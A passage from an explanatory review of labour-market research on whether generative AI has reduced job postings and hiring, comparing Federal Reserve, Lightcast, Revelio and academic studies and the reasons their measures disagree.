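This concession weakens the claim that ChatGPT had an immediate effect, but it makes a later effect of AI more plausible. Companies had more than a year to adopt the technology by 2024, so the objection that they couldn't have reorganized in six months no longer applies. The control also removes any hiring cut that a firm makes equally across all jobs because borrowing has become expensive. Interest rates could still explain the remaining decline if they led firms to cut some kinds of jobs more than others, for example those of developers on projects that would take years to pay off.

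The evidence from within firms has since weakened. After improving how they assign workers to occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the analysis on data up to June 2026. Under their original rules for which firms to include, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 5 percent, less than half the original estimate and no longer statistically significant. For the next most exposed fifth, it was about 12 percent and still significant. With looser rules, the figures were about 7 and 11 percent, both significant. All four estimates show a fall, but a larger fall in the second most exposed group is odd if AI is the cause.

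### A test at the New York Fed

In May 2026, Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published an event study of Lightcast postings on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Their measure of exposure to AI comes from Anthropic. A task scores high if AI could in theory do most of it, people actually use AI for it, and they mostly hand it over rather than work on it with AI. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task. For example, an occupation whose workers spend a fifth of their time on tasks that score 1 and the rest on tasks that score 0 would score 0.2.

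Audoly and colleagues counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2. Scores are low overall, with 40 percent of workers in occupations that score zero and fewer than 10 percent in occupations that score 0.4 or more. A low cutoff could hide an effect limited to the most exposed jobs by averaging them with jobs that AI barely affects, but the results were similar with other cutoffs.

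The researchers compared each quarter's postings for the two groups with those from the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release. The gap between the groups began to open before 2022, showed no clear break after the release and stopped growing after 2023.

A gap that opened before 2022 is also a problem for the interest-rate explanation, since the Federal Reserve didn't raise rates until March of that year. Employers may have anticipated the increases, or the gap may have had some earlier cause, such as the uneven recovery from the pandemic. The New York study gives good reason to doubt that AI started the gap, but it doesn't establish what did.

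The stable gap in postings that Audoly and colleagues found does not rule out AI gradually displacing workers, though they consider the two at odds. Postings measure the flow of new openings, and a lower flow can keep reducing employment for years. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, a fifth of whom leave each year, and employers hire 200 people a year to replace them. If hiring drops to 160 and stays there, employment falls to 960 after one year, 928 after two and about 902 after three. The gap in hiring stays constant while the gap in employment grows, so the stable gap in postings and the widening gap in Stanford's payroll data could both be accurate.

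Audoly and colleagues also compared junior with senior postings within highly exposed occupations, again using Lightcast's labels. The difference fluctuated from 2018 to 2025 with no clear trend. This supports the Google economists' finding with a different exposure measure and a formal test. It is evidence that employers are not cutting beginners' jobs in particular, but AI could still be reducing demand at both levels.

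The New York researchers concluded that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but isn't the main cause. They also cited the bank's surveys of local businesses, in which significantly more firms said AI had led them to retrain workers than to cut back on hiring.

### Do companies that adopt AI advertise fewer jobs?

Exposure scores don't show whether a particular employer has adopted AI. In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (March 2026), Liu and Webber of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether job postings fell after industries or individual firms adopted AI.

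The industry analysis used the Census Bureau's survey to measure the share of businesses in each of 72 industries that used AI or planned to within six months. It compared those shares with Lightcast postings one, three, six and twelve months later, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for events that affected the whole economy. Seven of the eight estimates were positive, meaning that more AI use went with more postings, but only one was statistically significant.

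These estimates are not very precise. The only negative one, for AI use six months earlier, was −0.03. At the average rate of AI use, 10 percent, that implies a fall in postings of about 0.3 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 4 percent fewer postings to 3 percent more, which includes the 2.6 percent reduction that Dodini and Smith estimated for Texas in 2025. The industry test makes a large negative effect unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

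The firm-level test is far more precise, with 7.3 million monthly observations of about a million firms. Here Liu and Webber measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. They compared each firm with itself over time. One month later, the coefficient was 0.082, which describes the difference between a firm with no AI postings and one that advertises nothing else. Almost no firm is like the second. On average, AI postings make up 1.6 percent of the total, so the effect at the average firm is:

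0.082 × 0.016 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent more postings

The increase is about one extra advertisement for every 800, and it falls to 0.04 percent after six months and practically zero after a year. Liu and Webber don't claim that AI caused even this small increase. A growing company may well advertise for AI specialists and other staff at the same time.

If companies tend to adopt AI while they are expanding, growth could hide a reduction in the jobs that AI replaces, which limits what the test can rule out. The measure also misses most ordinary use of AI. A company that gives its clerks a chatbot subscription doesn't need to advertise for machine-learning experience, so the measure would count it as a non-adopter. In 2025, 5.5 percent of firms advertised an AI-related job, while 10 percent of businesses in the Census survey reported using the technology.

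Liu and Webber write that AI doesn't appear to have driven the post-pandemic slowdown "even modestly". Both tests start in September 2023, more than a year after postings for the most exposed occupations peaked, so the results support this better for the later part of the slowdown than for its first year.

Liu and Webber also acknowledge that they counted all of a firm's or industry's postings together, so gains in one occupation can hide losses in another. If an insurer advertises for ten fewer claims clerks and ten more sales agents, its total doesn't change, but the clerks have fewer openings. Acemoglu and colleagues found a shift of this kind in the 2010s, when workplaces that hired AI specialists cut back on other positions. Liu and Webber accept that some workers may be having an unusually hard time finding a job because of AI.

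Researchers disagree less about the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP's payroll data that employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6 percent overall. They see no widespread displacement either. Findings on unemployment are less consistent. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found in 2025 that unemployment had risen less among more exposed workers, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Waldron's figures, which run to November 2025, show it rising more among those workers.

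### Lightcast's own view

Lightcast has also taken a public position. In *The AI Displacement Delusion*, Magrini, who heads its global research, argues that exposure to AI doesn't automatically lead to displacement, because employers decide how to redesign jobs and whether to train their staff. Magrini gives the example of health care, where AI can summarize notes and help analyze scans. With an aging population and too few workers, it may help clinicians keep up with demand rather than replace them. This is a reasonable argument about why displacement might not happen, but the article doesn't test whether it has.

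Another article on the company's website, *I'm About To Graduate. I'm Not Worried AI Will Replace Me*, makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Kamalapuram, a student working at the company, writes that Lightcast data indicate that AI adds to people's abilities rather than replacing them. The evidence is mainly lists of the skills that employers ask for, such as communication and leadership. Because these lists cover only jobs that employers still advertise, they can't show how many jobs employers have stopped advertising.

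Some of Lightcast's research is less reassuring. *Fault Lines*, a February 2026 report, warns that more jobs have become vulnerable to automation and that AI could replace over 70 percent of the skills needed in many editing and administrative roles. It advises organizations to invest in "comprehensive labor market intelligence", which Lightcast sells. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reports that 2.5 percent of US postings mention AI skills, up 55 percent in a year, and ends by offering readers custom research on AI.

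Lightcast profits if employers believe that AI is changing jobs and that they need data to manage the changes. That is a reason to be cautious about its interpretation of job postings, but not particularly about its counts. World Bank and Dallas Fed economists used those counts to reach the opposite conclusion.

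## Why the same postings support opposite conclusions

The Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Dallas both matched Lightcast postings to AI exposure scores based on Anthropic's data, and both found that postings fell further in the more exposed occupations. The Dallas Fed attributes part of the difference to AI, while the New York Fed doubts that AI started it.

### The comparison group

New York Fed economists, writing in Liberty Street Economics, compared occupations highly exposed to AI with all others. Dodini and Smith, at the Dallas Fed, compared occupations within the same industry. Suppose that software firms advertise 80 office jobs, which are highly exposed, and 20 other jobs, while hospitals advertise 20 office jobs and 80 others. If software firms halve all their postings and hospitals cut none, office postings fall from 100 to 60 and other postings from 100 to 90. The New York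 method would show a large gap, but the Dallas method would show none, because office and other postings fell by the same proportion within each industry.

Comparing jobs within industries might also narrow the gap that New York found before 2022. If restaurants and warehouses hired heavily as the pandemic eased, postings for occupations less exposed to AI would have grown faster than postings for more exposed ones, even with no change in demand for office workers.

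But postings for different occupations can also diverge within an industry. Hospitals might have started advertising fewer records jobs relative to nursing jobs in 2021 because of the pandemic or older software. Dodini and Smith don't discuss trends before 2022 in their text. Those trends are New York's main reason for doubting that AI is responsible.

The two banks also used their scores differently. New York split occupations at 0.2, so occupations at 0.19 and at zero both count as less exposed. Dallas used the score itself and estimated about 8 percent fewer postings for every 10-point increase, whether from 0 to 10 or from 30 to 40. The average score is only a little over 4, so most occupations must be near the bottom of the scale, and the few near the top, including software jobs, have a large influence on the estimate. Banks and retailers employ developers too, so if companies across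 industries hired too many in 2021 and then cut back, controlling for industry wouldn't remove the effect. Repeating the analysis without software jobs would show how much the estimate depends on them.

The best test would combine the two designs by estimating the gap within industries for every quarter since 2018. If the gap stayed near zero until late 2022 and then opened, that would support the Dallas result. If it was already growing in 2021, New York's doubts would apply to the Dallas result too.

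Going back that far creates another problem. Liu and Webber, the Federal Reserve Board economists who found no drop in postings after firms adopted AI, warn that the mix of jobs advertised online has probably changed over the years. If restaurants moved from window signs to job boards between 2018 and 2022, for example, postings for cooks would rise even if restaurants wanted no more cooks than before, and office jobs would seem to fall behind. Liu and Webber avoided the problem by using only data from after 2022, but this left them unable to check earlier trends.

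An earlier New York Fed post found that online listings after the pandemic were substantially lower in computing, business and finance, and higher in food preparation and health care. Listings also rose in office and administrative support, so they did not fall in every occupation exposed to AI. JOLTS, the federal survey of employers, counts openings however the employer advertises them. Comparing its figures for restaurants with restaurants' online postings would show how much of the increase in food preparation listings came from restaurants advertising more of their jobs online.

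### Remote work

Many of the jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that studies of AI and junior hiring may have measured the effect of remote work instead. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach remotely, which makes them less attractive to hire.

The researchers used 407 million Lightcast postings and 243 million hires from Revelio Labs, a company that assembles employment records from résumés and online profiles. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They measured each occupation's exposure to remote work as the share of its 2021–22 postings that offered remote work. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by exposure to remote work and by exposure to AI have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Software developers are near the top of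 both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

The table shows how much the junior share of new hires fell, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure. The estimates compare 2023–2025 with earlier years.

| Comparison | Exposure | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupations within states | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
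| Broad occupations within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Broad occupations within firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

The AI estimate shrinks by more than two-thirds when remote work is included, while the remote-work estimate changes little. This follows from a simple relationship:

AI estimate alone = AI estimate with remote work included + overlap × remote-work estimate with AI included

In the first comparison, the published figures imply an overlap of about 0.66. The right-hand side is then −0.41 + 0.66 × (−1.42), or about −1.35, which nearly matches the −1.34 in the table. Most of the apparent effect of AI was a difference between jobs with more and less remote work.

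Lambert and Schindler found a similar pattern in the share of postings that ask for no more than three years' experience. The AI estimate for that share changed sign once they included remote work. The remote-work result for hires also held when they left out computing jobs, so the technology bust alone doesn't explain it.

This comparison calls for caution because the two scores measure different things. The remote-work score reflects what employers offered, while the AI score estimates what the technology could do. A score based on actual behavior may predict hiring better even if remote work and AI matter equally. When Lambert and Schindler instead scored jobs by whether people could do them from home, AI exposure had the larger estimate in two of the firm-level tests on hires, though in one the difference was tiny (−1.23 against −1.22). Remote work had the larger estimate in the other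 22 of their 24 combinations of scores and tests. Their simulations suggest that random error in the AI score is unlikely to explain this result.

Lambert and Schindler have stronger evidence on remote work itself. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later shifted away from junior workers by an estimated 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, compared with firms whose jobs were similarly suited to remote work and AI. However, the postings at these firms were already drifting before the pandemic. Lambert and Schindler had no equivalent measure of which firms had adopted AI.

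*The Broken Ladder* covers only the balance between junior and senior workers, and only up to 2025. If a company used AI to replace a tenth of its staff at every level, its junior share would stay the same. The paper therefore challenges the claim that AI is hurting beginners in particular, but it doesn't contradict the Dallas estimate for postings as a whole.

A measure of actual AI use would help separate the two causes. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) builds one from Lightcast data by counting how often a firm's postings mention generative AI skills or tools. Across industries, it corresponds closely to how much companies discuss using generative AI in their earnings calls. Researchers could use it to compare office-based firms that adopted AI with those that didn't. If junior hiring fell only at the adopters, remote work couldn't be the reason. The measure would still miss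 firms that use AI without mentioning it in job postings.

### What counts as a junior job

New York's economists found that junior and senior postings in occupations exposed to AI moved roughly in parallel. They classified postings by Lightcast's seniority label rather than by the years of experience employers ask for, and the two methods can give different results for the same posting. The examples below are invented.

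| Advertisement | Lightcast's label | By stated experience |
|---|---|---|
| Junior analyst, no experience stated | Junior | Left out |
| Analyst, two years | Intermediate | Entry-level |
| Analyst, five years | Intermediate | Neither entry-level nor senior |
| Senior analyst, three years | Senior | Entry-level |

If an employer changes "analyst, two years" to "analyst, five years", a beginner loses an opening but the Lightcast label stays the same. A study that uses the label can therefore miss a rise in experience requirements. Researchers who use stated experience instead have to decide what to do with postings that don't mention any. Lambert and Schindler gave extra weight to some of the postings that stated experience, to make up for those that didn't.

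University of Minnesota Duluth's *You've got your degree–now what?* leaves them out. It counts Minnesota postings that ask for up to three years' experience as entry-level and those that ask for six or more as senior. After ChatGPT's release, the share of entry-level postings that were in highly exposed occupations fell by 7.6 percentage points, to 44.7 percent in March 2026, while those occupations' share of senior postings grew. This looks like the split between junior and senior jobs that New York didn't find.

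But the exposed occupations' share of entry-level postings had been nearly 60 percent in 2020. It must have fallen to about 52 percent by the time ChatGPT came out, so almost half of the decline happened before then. The analysis also doesn't control for industry or the wider economy. A different definition of "junior" can show a decline that doesn't appear under Lightcast's label, but it doesn't identify the cause.

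Figures from LinkUp, which collects postings from company websites, vary even more. One LinkUp analysis found that entry-level postings had fallen 70 percent since 2022. *AI Jobs*, LinkUp's 2026 white paper with the University of Maryland, draws on 155 million postings and reports 532,475 entry-level postings in the last quarter of 2025, 63 percent more than in early 2018.

The different starting dates explain part of the contrast, because 2022 was the peak of the boom. The definitions of "entry-level" must also differ. In the first analysis, fewer than 1 percent of listings were entry-level at the peak. Georgia CEO's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) reports that the share in the white paper was 12.6 percent in 2025.

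Revelio's postings show a decline, but they give less support to the idea that AI is to blame than Revelio suggests. Revelio Labs' *Is AI responsible for the rise in entry-level unemployment?* (2025) reports these changes since January 2023 in jobs that usually require at least some college:

| Type of job | High AI exposure | Low AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level | down over 40% | down 33% |
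| Other | down 27% | down 16% |

For every 100 entry-level postings at the start, there were later fewer than 60 in highly exposed jobs and 67 in less exposed ones, a difference of a little over 10 percent. For every 100 postings above entry level, there were later 73 in highly exposed jobs and 84 in less exposed ones, a difference of 13 percent. Entry-level postings fell more overall, but the gap between more and less exposed jobs was about the same size at both levels.

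Revelio Labs also ran a regression, in which an extra 10 points of AI exposure was associated with 11 percent less demand for entry-level workers and 7 percent more for others. Its example compares financial controllers, who have higher exposure, with project administrators. But companies have probably always hired few beginners as financial controllers. Revelio lists controls for industry and time but none for lasting differences between occupations, so the result may partly reflect differences that predate AI.

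Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by applying both definitions to the same postings and then checking who got the jobs. They could also follow individual employers to see whether the experience requirement in advertisements for the same position rose from two years to five.

### When the job changes instead

Most studies give each occupation one exposure score for the whole period, which hides any change in what employers ask its workers to do. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, instead scored 9.4 million individual advertisements, drawn from the 188 million that Lightcast collected between January 2021 and June 2025. One language model listed the tasks in each advertisement, and another classified each task by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality.

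They then split the change in average exposure into three parts:

change in exposure = different jobs advertised + tasks rewritten + both together

Suppose half of all postings are for clerks, with an exposure of 0.8, and half are for sales staff, with an exposure of 0.3. The average is 0.55. Employers then shift their postings to 40 percent clerks and 60 percent sales staff and drop report-writing from the sales jobs, which lowers those jobs' exposure to 0.2. The new average is 0.44.

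The shift from clerks to sales staff accounts for 0.05 of the 0.11 fall, and the rewritten sales jobs account for another 0.05. The last 0.01 arises because the rewritten jobs also became more common. A study with fixed scores would measure only the 0.05 from the shift to sales staff.

In the real postings, Wang and colleagues found that changes in the mix of jobs advertised accounted for 52 percent of the fall in average AI exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onward. Rewritten tasks within jobs accounted for 39.5 percent, and the combination of the two for 8.5 percent. Exposure scores that stay fixed for each job would therefore miss nearly half of the fall. These percentages don't measure job losses.

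About 71 percent of the fall in senior postings came from a change in which jobs employers advertised, while the change in junior postings was spread more broadly across all three parts. Employers may therefore be changing what beginners do as well as how many they want, which a count of junior postings can't show.

The timing again suggests that other causes may be involved. Average AI exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, fell in 2023, and then partly recovered. Employers can also rewrite an advertisement without changing the work. Interviews or records of what new hires do would show whether the tasks had changed.

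A job's exposure can also rise because AI improves while the job stays the same. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) updates its exposure scores as AI advances, and its latest data run to the first half of 2026. The number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8 percent for each standard-deviation increase in exposure, with the largest declines in the most recent periods. Those declines were mostly in office support, particularly customer service, and not in the technical jobs where AI's abilities had advanced most. AI's greater ability to do a job's tasks evidently isn't enough to predict where employment will fall.

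### From postings to jobs

Even a perfect estimate of AI's effect on postings wouldn't give the number of jobs lost. Suppose a hypothetical occupation has 1,000 workers, and 200 leave and 200 join each year. If employers cut hiring by 8 percent, 184 people join and employment falls to 984, a drop of only 1.6 percent. If departures also fall to 184, perhaps because workers see fewer openings elsewhere, employment doesn't change.

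If the cut lasts and a fifth of the workers keep leaving each year, employment eventually settles at 920, which is also 8 percent lower. An estimate of lost jobs therefore needs to account for how many workers leave and how long the cut lasts.

This calculation starts with hires, but postings are an imperfect guide to hiring. An employer may advertise a job it never fills or never intended to fill. Suppose a company posts 250 advertisements, hires 200 people and has no real plans to fill the other 50 positions. If it stops posting those 50, its advertisements fall by 20 percent and its hiring stays the same. In The Banner's *Hiring is slowing and unemployment rates are rising*, Zack Mabel, research director at Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, says postings are becoming a less accurate guide to hiring.

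Repeated advertisements could exaggerate the fall in postings since 2022. Because of Lightcast's 60-day window, a job that an employer keeps readvertising for five months can count three times. Jobs take longer to fill when workers are scarce, as they were in 2022. If the employer later filled the same job within two months, the count would drop from three to one even if hiring had not fallen.

Large employers can also move the totals on their own. Hatton's *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* reports that the share of US postings seeking AI skills fell from 2.0 percent in 2022 to 1.6 percent in 2023, even as companies were investing heavily in AI. Lightcast attributed the drop to Amazon, Deloitte and other big recruiters of AI specialists cutting their postings. Amazon had also shifted its postings from software developers toward delivery drivers and packers.

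If an occupation has 10,000 postings nationally and one company cuts its own from 1,500 to 500, the national count falls by 10 percent even though no other employer has changed anything. Repeating an analysis without the largest employers would show whether the decline is widespread.

Records of actual hires avoid many of these problems. Lee Tucker's Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* uses them to trace the fall in young people's employment mainly to reduced hiring. It estimates that interest-rate changes may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025, which leaves most of it unexplained. But the records identify employers' industries, not workers' occupations, so they can't show whether a bank hired fewer analysts or fewer tellers.

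The Dallas Fed likewise reports that employment among people under 25 fell because new entrants struggled to find work, not because of layoffs. Atkinson and Yamco, also at the Dallas Fed, calculate that if the entire drop in employment among the youngest, most AI-exposed workers since November 2022 had become unemployment, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points. They add that something other than AI, such as education, might explain the pattern.

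To measure how many jobs a fall in postings represents, researchers would need to link each employer's postings to its payroll, with occupations recorded in both. They could then see how many postings led to a hire, how many people left, and whether employment fell in the occupations the employer had stopped advertising.
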